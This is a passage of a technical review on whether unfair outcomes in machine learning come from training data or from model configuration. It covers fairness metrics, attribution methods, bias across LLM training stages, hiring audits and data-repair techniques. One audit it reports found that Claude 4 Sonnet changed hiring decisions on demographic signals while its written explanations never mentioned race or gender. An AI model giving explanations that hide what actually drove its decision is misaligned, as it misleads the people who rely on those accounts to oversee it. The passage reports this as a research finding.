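TPR<sub>A</sub> = Σ<sub>x</sub> P(x | qualified, A) · f(x) = Σ<sub>x</sub> P(x | qualified, B) · f(x) = TPR<sub>B</sub>

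The same holds for the false positive rates. No choice of algorithm, hyperparameters or cut-off can produce a gap in the population, although a small test sample may show one by chance.

If the model does receive the attribute, the argument also requires the learner to treat the groups symmetrically, meaning that swapping the group names throughout the training data would only swap how the model treats the two groups. If the groups also have the same number of records, a gap in favour of A is as likely as an equal gap in favour of B, so the signed gap averages zero over many training samples. The EOD of a single model can still be above zero because EOD is the absolute value of the gap.

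A systematic disparity therefore requires some difference in the data, as long as the configuration is symmetric. This is a better argument than LeCun's process of elimination, and it fits Hall and colleagues' finding that networks showed no amplification when group and class were unrelated. If the configuration is asymmetric, identical data can produce a gap, for example when a bank uses a cut-off of 0.5 for group A and 0.7 for group B.

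The argument does not show that the data contain errors, because data can differ between groups even when every record is correct. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, give examples of such differences. Students from richer families may get higher test scores at every level of ability because they have better access to test preparation. Test scores may also predict college grades more reliably for rich students than for poor ones.

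Nor does the argument determine the size of the gap. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, imagine a company that hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants while people made the decisions. It then trains software on those decisions, with gender as the only feature. Every woman scores 0.49 and every man 0.51, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the company hires every man and no women. Plecko and Bareinboim divide the gap in hiring rates as follows:

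gap in decisions (100 points) = gap in past outcomes (2 points) + gap added by the cut-off (98 points)

With a cut-off of 0.48, the company would hire everyone, so the gap would be zero and the cut-off's contribution would be −2 points. The same small difference in the data can therefore lead to no gap or to the largest gap possible, depending on the cut-off.

*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of English learners' work, uses a similar subtraction to measure bias amplification. The method is simple, but it depends on a particular baseline. In the hiring example, the 2 points assigned to the data are the gap that would remain if the company hired by a lottery in which each applicant's chance equalled their score, and few companies hire that way.

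The subtraction also attributes all disparity beyond that in past outcomes to the cut-off, which is correct only if the score is the best possible prediction. In Plecko and Bareinboim's analysis of COMPAS, race had no statistically significant direct effect on recorded reoffending but did have one on the commercial risk score, so the score added to the disparity before anyone applied a cut-off.

### The mirror argument for configuration

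A bank that approves everyone has a true positive rate and a false positive rate of 1 in both groups, so its EOD and AOD are zero no matter how skewed its data are. Every dataset therefore has at least one configuration that produces no gap, and a disparity requires a configuration that responds to differences between applicants.

Finding a setting that removes a gap is weak evidence that configuration is the main source, as is the parallel argument for data. The finding means little unless the model must also be accurate. Parfait-ML required accuracy, but on German Credit the requirement was loose enough to allow models that approved nearly everyone.

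Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, propose a stricter standard. An algorithm is improvable if another permissible algorithm is more accurate for each group and also less unfair, by amounts that the analyst sets in advance. To test this, the analyst:

1. splits the data at random and uses one part to find a promising alternative
2. measures on the other part whether the alternative is better by the required amounts, and calculates a p-value
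3. repeats this with several random splits and takes the median p-value
4. concludes that the algorithm is improvable only if the median is below half the usual significance level.

Unlike Parfait-ML's ranges, the test's result comes from people whose records were not used to guide the search. Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to the hospital setting that Obermeyer and colleagues had studied, and found that large improvements in fairness were possible without any loss of accuracy. They could not establish that accuracy could be greatly improved without any loss of fairness.

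Requiring accuracy for each group prevents a developer from closing a gap by treating everyone worse. Liang and colleagues examine when doing so could still be defensible. They call a set of features group-balanced if each group's best rule gives that group a lower error than the other group. Otherwise the features are group-skewed, as may happen when a hospital records data more accurately for high-income patients than for low-income ones.

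Raising both groups' errors to narrow the gap between them can sometimes be justified on fairness grounds when features are group-skewed, but never when they are group-balanced. This is because, with group-skewed features, there are some models for which every change that narrows the gap further raises the error of at least one group. How much of a disparity the configuration could remove therefore depends partly on how much accuracy people are willing to give up, and for which groups.

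### When each factor looks like the whole cause

In the earlier example of label bias with a proxy, flipped labels lower group B's score to 0.48, while group A's stays at 0.60. The table shows the EOD for correct and flipped labels at two cut-offs.

| | Cut-off 0.45 | Cut-off 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0 | 0 |
| Flipped labels | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a bank has always used a cut-off of 0.50, and the labels in its records then become corrupted. Its EOD jumps from 0 to 1, so the data look like the whole cause. A second bank has always had corrupted labels and raises its cut-off from 0.45 to 0.50. Its EOD also jumps from 0 to 1, so the cut-off looks like the whole cause. If a third bank has correct labels and a cut-off of 0.45, either change alone would leave its EOD at 0.

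Working backwards from the gap doesn't help, because correcting the labels would remove all of it and so would lowering the cut-off. Each factor then accounts for 100%. Luo and colleagues discuss the same problem with lung cancer, using these rates from an older study:

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.12% | 0.67% |
| Smokers | 0.95% | 4.51% |

For people with both exposures, removing smoking would eliminate 85% of the risk and removing asbestos would eliminate 79%, which adds up to 164%.

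Averaging over many cases gives a single answer, but that answer depends on which cases are common. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, point out that the strength of a cause depends on how common its complementary causes are. Suppose that 80% of banks have flipped labels, 10% use the cut-off of 0.50, and the two are unrelated. Flipping correct labels would then raise the EOD by 0.10 on average, while raising the cut-off from 0.45 to 0.50 would raise it by 0.80. If the two percentages were reversed, the labels would look eight times as important as the cut-off, even though the software worked the same way.

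### The Shapley split

The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, avoids choosing a single baseline. It introduces the factors in every possible order and averages how much each one adds. For the labels in the bank example:

labels' share = ½ [EOD(flipped, 0.45) − EOD(correct, 0.45)] + ½ [EOD(flipped, 0.50) − EOD(correct, 0.50)]

= ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = ½

The cut-off gets the other half. Functional analysis of variance would instead give a third to each factor and a third to their interaction. Luo and colleagues' rule for sharing responsibility leads to the same calculation as the Shapley value. It assigns 51.8% of the responsibility for the lung cancer to smoking, 45.6% to asbestos and 2.7% to neither.

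The shares add up, but they depend on how people count the factors. The gap at the bank also required a proxy. If the proxy counts as a separate factor, the labels, the proxy and the cut-off each get a third, and the data account for two-thirds of the gap. If the bank used a decision tree, the gap also required a minimum leaf size low enough to isolate group B. If the leaf size counts too, each of the four factors gets a quarter, and the data's share returns to half.

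The split also depends on which options people compare. The table illustrates this by applying the Shapley calculation to three pairs of face-sharpening methods, using Laszkiewicz and colleagues' scores for how unevenly failures fell across racial categories. In each row, the total is the increase in score from the better method trained on racially balanced photographs to the worse method trained on photographs of mostly white people.

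| Methods compared | Total increase | Share due to photographs | Share due to method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE and Posterior Sampling | 0.30 | 38% | 62% |
| DDRM and Posterior Sampling | 0.66 | 50% | 50% |
| pSp and fair-pSp | 0.21 | 79% | 21% |

All three rows come from the same experiment with the same two sets of photographs. A Shapley split can describe one comparison accurately, but it can't show whether data or configuration is the main source in general.

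### A limit that no model can beat

Another approach is to ask how well any model could do with the data available. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) divides discrimination into two kinds, named with terms from the study of uncertainty. Aleatoric discrimination is inherent in the data distribution, while epistemic discrimination comes from choices in model development and from not knowing the best fair model.

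They define the limit, which they call FairFront, as the highest accuracy that any model h can reach while keeping its disparity at or below a chosen level α:

FairFront(α) = max<sub>h</sub> P(h(X) = Y), subject to disparity(h) ≤ α

Here X stands for the features and Y for the recorded outcome. The limit measures aleatoric discrimination. A model's epistemic discrimination is how far it falls short:

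epistemic discrimination of h = FairFront(disparity of h) − accuracy of h

Suppose the best possible accuracy on a bank's data is 85% with no limit on disparity and 82% with a disparity of at most 0.05. A model with a disparity of 0.05 and an accuracy of 80% is five points below the unrestricted best. Two of those points are due to how the bank built the model. The other three are due to the data, since no model with a disparity of at most 0.05 can exceed 82% on it.

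Nobody can try every possible model, so Wang and colleagues describe a model by how often it makes each prediction for each combination of group and true outcome. With two groups and two outcomes, that takes only eight numbers. Some sets of eight numbers are impossible to achieve because a model can't separate people whose features are alike. Their algorithm starts with too generous a limit, finds the condition that the proposed solution violates most, adds that condition and solves the problem again. This gives an estimated upper bound on accuracy.

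Wang and colleagues compared this bound with existing methods for reducing disparity on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and a survey of American high school students. The best methods came very close to the bound. The researchers conclude that these methods already remove most epistemic discrimination on standard tabular datasets, and that developing more methods for such data would bring diminishing returns.

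They then deleted values at random from Adult and COMPAS. Each feature had a 10% chance of being missing for men and for white defendants, and a 10%, 50% or 70% chance for women and for Black defendants. They filled each gap with the feature's most common value. As more values went missing for the disadvantaged group, the limit fell, and so did the accuracy that a leading fairness method could reach at a given disparity.

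The near-optimal results apply to models that developers had adjusted for fairness, so they do not show that disparities in ordinary models come mostly from the data. The researchers also trained and tested the models on the same people to keep sampling error out of the comparison, but a model will usually do worse on new applicants.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic discrimination also doesn't match the one between data and configuration. The limit assumes perfect knowledge of the distribution, as if the developer had unlimited records. Harm caused by having too few records for a group therefore counts as epistemic, although most people would call it a data problem.

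Some of the developer's choices, however, count as aleatoric. Wang and colleagues used six of the 14 features in Adult, and the limit they calculated applies to that reduced table. The limit also depended on how they filled in missing values, and a better method might have raised it.

### Bias, variance and noise

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) divide the gap between two groups' error rates into three parts. They imagine training the same algorithm on many random samples of the same size.

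- **Noise** is the error that even the best possible prediction would make with the available features.
- **Bias** is the error that arises when the algorithm's typical prediction differs from the best possible one. This is a statistical term and does not imply prejudice.
- **Variance** is the error that arises because models trained on different samples disagree with the typical prediction.

Each group's average error is the sum of its three parts, so the gap Γ between groups A and B is:

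Γ = | (N<sub>A</sub> − N<sub>B</sub>) + (B<sub>A</sub> − B<sub>B</sub>) + (V<sub>A</sub> − V<sub>B</sub>) |

For yes-or-no predictions, the formula weights some of the terms, because when the typical prediction is wrong, a prediction that differs from it is sometimes right. The three differences can also have opposite signs and partly cancel. The numbers below are invented as an example.

| | Noise | Bias | Variance | Total error |
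|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 1% | 1% | 12% |
| Group B | 13% | 6% | 5% | 24% |
| Gap | 3 points | 5 points | 4 points | 12 points |

A more flexible model can reduce a difference in bias, more training records can reduce a difference in variance, and new features can reduce a difference in noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between the groups, a model can close the gap only by using new information or by adding bias or variance. In practice, closing it without new information often means making predictions worse for the group with the lower error.

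They tested the approach on three tasks. When predicting income on Adult, a random forest missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records reduced this gap by 40%. They estimated that a gap of about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited records. This may help explain why Zhang and Harman found no benefit from larger samples, since more records reduce only the part of a gap that comes from variance.

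The remaining gap on Adult was concentrated in certain jobs. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that more detailed job categories could help.

The second task was to predict deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. The researchers estimated that more records would not reduce these errors and recommended adding features such as laboratory results.

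The third task was to predict book review scores from the text of the reviews. The average squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men, and only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. The projected errors with unlimited reviews were almost the same for both groups, which suggests that noise contributed little to the disparity. When the researchers added reviews of books by women and kept the number for books by men fixed, the error for books by women fell below the error for books by men. Collecting more data for the smaller group therefore looked sufficient to remove the disparity, though it would have done little for the cancer patients.

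Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the parts are hard to measure. On the Adult dataset, three methods of estimating noise gave upper bounds of 0.04, 0.19 and 0.29 for men. The projections to unlimited data also assume that errors keep falling along the same type of curve.

Some disparities also have more than one remedy. In the example of short credit histories, a minimum leaf size of 250 prevented the tree from learning that most such applicants in group B repay. The bank can remove this statistical bias either by lowering the minimum or by collecting enough records from group B to fill a leaf. The formula is useful for choosing what to try next, but a large bias term does not prove that the configuration was the main source.

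### If the recorded labels are wrong

Both methods treat the recorded labels as correct. Chen and colleagues place historical bias in labels outside the scope of their work, and Wang and colleagues measure accuracy against the labels in each dataset. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argues more broadly that "accuracy" in this field often means only agreement with known labels, which may be wrong.

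The example of the bank with flipped labels shows how much this matters. Suppose the groups are the same size and group membership is the only useful information in the features.

| Decision | EOD | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve A and refuse B (cut-off 0.50) | 1 | 56% | 50% |
| Approve everyone (cut-off 0.45) | 0 | 54% | 60% |

On the recorded labels, no model can exceed 56% accuracy, or 54% if it has no gap. Both models are at Wang and colleagues' limit, so neither has any epistemic discrimination. The method would attribute the whole disparity to the data and calculate that removing it lowers accuracy by two percentage points.

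On the true labels, approving everyone is the most accurate policy. The model that refuses group B is ten points less accurate, and all of that shortfall is epistemic, even though the model makes the same decisions as it did when scored on the recorded labels. Chen and colleagues' method gives a similar reversal. The gap in the share of qualified applicants refused is entirely noise when measured on the recorded labels and entirely bias when measured on the true ones.

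Experiments suggest that this can happen outside invented examples. *ABCFair* (2024) trained models on the biased labels in a school performance dataset that has both a biased and an unbiased label for each pupil. Fairer models were less accurate when tested on the biased labels but more accurate when tested on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. *How to be fair?* (2024) describes an earlier experiment by Wick and colleagues, who deliberately corrupted a dataset, tested six models on both fair and corrupted labels, and argued that the supposed conflict between accuracy and fairness is false.

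Few real datasets have a second, more trustworthy set of labels, so most developers can't check which case applies to them. *ABCFair* calls for researchers to create more such datasets.

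## Large language models: training text, later tuning and settings in use

The methods in the previous section estimate how much of a disparity comes from one dataset and how much from one configuration. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from several datasets in turn, and different companies may choose the settings at each stage. Employers use these models to screen job applications, so it matters which stage a disparity comes from.

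### From raw text to a decision

A typical model goes through five stages:

1. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions.
2. In instruction tuning, it trains on requests paired with suitable responses.
3. In preference tuning, it trains on pairs of responses, one better than the other. Some developers first train a separate reward model to score responses.
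4. Whoever runs the model may compress it by storing its weights with fewer digits.
5. The company that uses the model writes a prompt and chooses sampling settings, such as the temperature.

The temperature τ controls how random the output is. If the model gives each possible next word v a score z<sub>v</sub>, the probability of choosing that word is:

P(v) = exp(z<sub>v</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>w</sub> exp(z<sub>w</sub>/τ)

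Suppose a model could continue a story about an engineer with "he" or "she", and it scores "he" 0.5 higher. It writes "he" 62% of the time at a temperature of 1, 92% at 0.2 and always at 0. A low temperature can turn a slight tendency into a fixed rule, much as the cut-off did for the company that had hired 49% of women and 51% of men.

Tuning is itself training, so what counts as data or configuration depends on the stage and on who is making the choices. Tuning starts from the pretrained weights, θ<sub>1</sub>, and uses a second dataset, D<sub>2</sub>, with its own settings, h<sub>2</sub>. For the developer who does the tuning, D<sub>2</sub> is data and the choice of θ<sub>1</sub> is a setting. An employer who buys the finished model can choose only the prompt and sampling settings. As with the health program's prediction target, naming the stage that changed is clearer than calling the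 change data or configuration.

### What the pretraining text contributes

Most developers keep their training text secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the text used to train its OLMo models. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) sampled up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations from the first OLMo model's training text. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones.

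The base model then generated text about the same occupations. In the sample, the split between male and female words was on average 25 percentage points away from even. In the base model's output it was 35 points away, so the model amplified the imbalance. Two tuned versions were closer to even than the base model, at 21 and 25 points, and both wrote about women more often.

This comparison shows that the text and the output resemble each other, but it does not test whether changing the text changes the output. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tests this with models small enough to pretrain repeatedly. For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the collection about 59% larger. Bias had grown steadily during training on the original text, but it no longer did so with the added copies. When the researchers instead duplicated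 the same number of random sentences, bias fell only slightly, so most of the benefit came from the gender balance rather than the extra text. The results varied little across random seeds.

Larger models trained on more varied material are not reliably fairer. Tan and colleagues also tested models that answer questions about images, with up to 109 billion parameters, and still found gaps between groups. A model's size was only weakly related to its fairness.

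### What tuning changes

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) examined OLMo 3 7B at four stages: the base model, instruction tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. At each stage, the model wrote stories about workers in 15 occupations without being told their gender, and a second model classified the gender of each character.

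Compared with the base model, the odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after instruction tuning, 2.77 times after preference tuning and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If the base model wrote about women half the time for an occupation, the model would do so 70%, 73% and 76% of the time after these three stages. The rise from the base model is clear, but the confidence intervals for the later stages overlap so much that their order is uncertain. The base model also needed a differently worded prompt, which may explain part of the rise.

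The ranking of occupations remained stereotyped, with secretaries most likely to be portrayed as women and carpenters least likely. This disparity is in how the stories represent people, not in decisions about anyone's job.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, gave 29 models pairs of résumés for 177 occupations and asked which candidate to hire. Each résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status, which the researchers varied independently of qualifications. The tuned models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

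Ten tuned models were compared with their base versions to isolate the effect of tuning. The effects of being female or Black were about five times as large after tuning, and the penalty for disability was about two and a half times as large. Two of the ten comparisons share a base model, and a third pairs a tuned model with the base of a slightly earlier release, but the pattern does not depend on any one company's models.

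The base models' small gaps between groups are weak evidence of fairness, because these models also hardly responded to qualifications. A model that picks almost at random treats groups alike, as the heavily noised private models in an earlier section did. Tuning made the weights on qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. Relative to qualifications, gender and race gained some influence and the disability penalty shrank, but disabled candidates still lost more decisions than before tuning.

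The two studies differ on how much the tuning data explain these changes. Gadhia and colleagues counted words in OLMo 3's instruction-tuning data and found that female words were only 7.7% more common than male words and that mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly male. They conclude that neither finding explains the shift towards women.

Wang and colleagues found that disability came up nearly as often as race and gender in the safety part of the same dataset. But examples that advocated equal standing for disabled people were 34% rarer than those for gender and 40% rarer than those for race. This could explain why tuning helped some groups and not others, and it shows why counting mentions of a group is a crude test of whether data matter. The comparison covers only three groups in one dataset. A stronger test would add examples about disability and tune the model again.

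### Swapping the tuning data

Comparing a model before and after tuning shows that tuning matters, but not whether the result depends more on the base model or on the tuning examples. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the two by swapping tuning data between models. They studied cognitive biases, such as choosing differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" instead of a "10% mortality rate". These are reasoning errors, not discrimination, although stereotyping was one of the 32 biases they tested.

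In one study, researchers tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds for every combination. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models tuned on the same data. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how clearly the models formed groups, grouping them by base model scored 0.104 and grouping them by tuning data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so neither factor came close to determining the whole pattern.

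One result suggests that the two stages interact, with the base model setting the direction of a tendency that becomes visible only after tuning. The test measured whether a model judges an argument by its logic or by how believable its conclusion is. Both base models scored close to zero. After each had its usual tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the tuning data, most models kept the direction associated with their base.

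Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. But their two base models also differ in architecture and size, so "pretraining" here includes configuration as well as text. They also tuned only a small set of added weights, which may have reduced the effect of the tuning data. However, publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, in which other people had tuned all the weights, showed the same pattern.

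Bias scores also depended on the random seed. For some biases, the score was near zero with one seed and much higher with another, so a single tuned model is weak evidence of how its tuning data affects bias.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, suggest a way to reconcile the evidence for pretraining and for tuning, though their study did not measure discrimination. They asked OLMo 3 to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly, and checked whether it still favoured the same answer when they put the question in other everyday settings. Preferences that persisted across wordings were about as common in the base model (9.8% of questions) as in the final one (12.6%), while those that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. If group disparities behave similarly, pretraining would explain those that appear in every context,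 and tuning would explain many of those that vary with the prompt.

Preference tuning can also carry over tendencies from a base model that the developer never intended as a source of judgments. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a 2026 study, found that reward models kept value leanings from their base models. More preference data narrowed the difference between models based on Llama and Gemma. In a further test with Qwen, another model family, a gap remained even after 100,000 preferences.

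### Dialect prejudice, in 2024 and since

A 2024 study in *Nature* by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues compared how language models judge text in African American English and in standard American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when the prompt mentioned race, but negative ones when only the dialect implied it. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) adds that this hidden prejudice was especially strong in models tuned on human feedback, and cites later work in which further preference tuning reduced explicit bias but not implicit bias.

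The problem persists in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations. All 19 rated text in African American English as less professional and its writers as less educated and less employable, though the difference in employability was statistically significant for 14 of them. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) found hidden dialect bias in judgments about housing, in tests that also included two Nigerian varieties of English.

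One exception comes from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), which found that six models all assigned a higher probability to a continuation in standard English, even after a passage in African American English. But when the researchers offered a choice of continuations, Gemma-3 picked the matching dialect 63.4% of the time.

The pretraining text is an obvious possible source of discrimination. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major collections, partly because quality filters remove it. It also cites evidence that reward models tend to score the dialect lower, so preference tuning may reinforce the bias. The annotation study attributes the bias to training data, arguing that no one company's training process can explain it because it is consistent across organisations. Shared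 tuning methods could also explain that consistency. Repeating the test on base and tuned versions of the same models would help to separate the effects of pretraining text and tuning.

### Compression

Compression mostly harmed rare cases in image models, but its effect on language models is less predictable. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compressed ten models in five ways and compared their answers with those of the originals. On some tests, up to 21% of answers switched from biased to unbiased or the reverse, yet the overall score stayed the same because the changes cancelled out.

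Most changes happened where the model had been nearly undecided. If it gives "cannot tell" a probability of 51% and a stereotyped answer 49%, a small rounding error can reverse their order. Answers with high uncertainty were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. When the researchers made a model less certain before compressing it, more answers changed, which supports this explanation.

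The overall score also hid differences between groups. Bias grew by up to 18.6% for some groups and fell by up to 14.1% for others. These are the extremes among many groups and models, not typical changes. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that compression increased stereotyping but generally did not widen the gap between groups.

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested newer models, mainly Qwen3.6-27B, at several levels of compression. At every level, the model refused about 98% of harmful requests and avoided biased multiple-choice answers about 97% of the time. But an independent judge found stereotypes in about a quarter of its answers to open questions.

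According to the paper's summary, increased bias is the principal side effect of compression, but its figures do not establish this. The independent judge found stereotypes in 23.8% of answers at the lightest compression it scored and 26.6% at the strongest. With a second judge, from the same family as the tested model, the rate rose from 4.2% to 7.8%. Ferrara describes the increase as provisional. There is firmer evidence that short tests miss bias that appears when a model writes at length. Reasoning before answering roughly halved the stereotypes for Qwen but made no difference for Gemma.

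### Changing only the prompt

Audits of finished models can hold every weight fixed and change only the prompt. Most give the model two applications that differ only in a name or another sign of group membership, then compare how often each group gets a "yes". Unlike the EOD, this comparison does not require knowing who is qualified.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used real résumés with changed names and told the models not to discriminate. When given little information about the employer, the open models they tested showed racial gaps of less than two percentage points. The researchers then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed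 gaps of 6 to 9 points. The racial gaps all favoured Black candidates over white ones, and the gender gaps favoured women.

Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description, but the gaps stayed about the same size. Asking the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering made the racial gap disappear. The gap returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That instruction works like a higher cut-off because it moves more candidates close to the acceptance threshold, where a small preference can decide the outcome.

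The written explanations did not reveal the problem. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. The researchers had more success by altering the open models internally, moving signals of race and gender to a neutral midpoint, which kept the gaps below 2.5 points. The disparity had appeared when they changed the prompt, but it also depended on what the models had learned.

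Karvonen and Marks tested models from 2024 and 2025. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave the same prompt and 24,024 pairs of candidates to 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black-sounding names and four showed no clear gap. The largest gap was 3.01 points. The prompt included the firm and job title but did not describe company culture or demand selectivity, which may be why the gaps were smaller than those Karvonen and Marks found.

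Lending and consumer finance have fewer such audits. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) varied race and credit score in mortgage applications and, as its title indicates, distinguishes fair decisions from biased processing inside the model. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) rewrote complaints about financial companies in styles associated with different ages, education levels, social classes and places, then had three models decide what remedy each customer should get.

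In the main test, on 1,000 complaints, the rate of monetary remedies differed between groups by no more than half a percentage point. But two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, and most of these differences were not linked to a group. An audit of group averages would therefore find almost nothing, even though a customer could still lose money because of how a complaint was worded.

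Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This reduced GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its social class gap by 87%, but it reversed two gaps in another model, Jev.

Even irrelevant details in a prompt can affect a model's answers. *Guilt by Association* (2026) found that mentioning something associated with women raised the share of answers in which the model guessed that a person was female from 14.2% to 34.8%, although the person in the prompt had nothing to do with the thing mentioned.

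Sampling settings had less consistent effects. Thaler and colleagues found that sampling method and prompt type together explained less than 3% of the variation in how often their models wrote about women. Gadhia and colleagues' estimates imply that raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 cut the odds of a female character by about 60%, roughly enough to undo the effect of instruction tuning. These results are compatible because occupation accounts for so much of the variation that even a substantial effect of temperature can be a small share of it.

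### What outsiders cannot test

How much anyone outside the company can learn about the source of a disparity depends on what the developer releases.

| What the developer releases | What outsiders can change or compare |
|---|---|
| Access to the finished model only | Prompts and, in some cases, sampling settings |
| The finished model's weights | Also compression, further tuning and internal signals |
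| The base model's weights as well | Also the model before and after tuning |
| The training text and every intermediate version | Also each stage of training and the text behind it |

The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues shows the limits of the first row. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 points. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no clear gap. The researchers suggest that changes in tuning caused the reversal. But the three models may also differ in pretraining text, architecture and size, and OpenAI has not released the information outsiders would need to compare these explanations. The contrast between 2023 and later years also depends on one older model.

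Wang and colleagues could compare models before and after tuning only for Llama, Qwen and OLMo, because those developers had released base versions. Only OLMo has fully open training data. For Llama and Qwen, outsiders can see that tuning changed the decisions but cannot examine the examples that caused the change.

Even with full disclosure, the source of a model's answers can remain unclear. Vo and colleagues searched OLMo 3's tuning data for examples that could explain the answers it favours, but could trace only a small fraction of those answers to a particular example. The most direct test is to change the pretraining text and train the model again from scratch, but this is so expensive that it has mostly been done with small models, whose results may not carry over to commercial ones.

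## What the answer changes for testing, repair and legal duties

Developers who find a disparity usually start by changing either the training data or the learning configuration, depending on which they blame, and leave the other as it is. Lawmakers face a similar choice between regulating datasets and regulating finished models.

### Repairing the data

Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021), in *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, start from the view that bias comes from earlier decisions about which data to collect and how to label them. Their method, Fair-SMOTE, works as follows:

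1. It divides the training records into four groups by outcome and protected attribute, such as women with high incomes.
2. It adds artificial records to the three smaller groups until all four are the same size. Each artificial record is a slightly altered copy of a real one, based on its two nearest neighbours in the same group.
3. It trains a logistic regression on the balanced records and makes a prediction for each person. It then switches everyone's protected attribute, predicts again and deletes every record whose prediction changes.
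4. It trains the final model on the records that remain. The test records stay as they were.

The older method SMOTE balances only the outcomes, which can make a disparity worse. In Adult, 86% of the high earners are men, so most of the artificial high earners SMOTE creates are men too. The table shows results for logistic regression on Adult by sex, including results for Fairway, a 2020 method that deletes suspect records and then tunes the hyperparameters.

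| Method | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy | EOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| SMOTE | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Fair-SMOTE | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| Fairway | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.03 |

Fair-SMOTE nearly closed the gap and found far more of the high earners. But it also classed more than three times as many low earners as high earners, and its accuracy fell below the 76% that a model would score by predicting a low income for everyone. (Fairway's accuracy should be about 0.79 if its other two rates are right, so at least one of its figures is probably wrong.)

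Across ten datasets and three algorithms, Fair-SMOTE and Fairway tied on EOD in 31 of 36 comparisons. Fair-SMOTE's F1 score was higher in 20 and lower in two.

The third step has a weak justification because its test does not check the labels. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the records that fail this test, between 3% and 19% of each original dataset, as having biased labels. But if a model scores a man 0.52 and an otherwise identical woman 0.48, and the cut-off is 0.5, both records fail whether or not their labels are correct. The test shows that this model uses sex near its cut-off. The researchers acknowledge that a different model might flag different records, so even this search for faults in the data depends on the configuration.

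Li, Meng and colleagues (2022) blame the features instead. In *Training Data Debugging for the Fairness of Machine Learning Software*, they use linear regression to predict each feature x from the protected attribute s:

x = a + b·s + remainder

If b differs significantly from zero, they keep only the remainder. Suppose incomes average $50,000 in group A and $40,000 in group B. An income of $45,000 then becomes −$5,000 for an applicant from A and +$5,000 for one from B. This removes the difference between the group averages from the model's input but keeps how each applicant compares with others in their own group.

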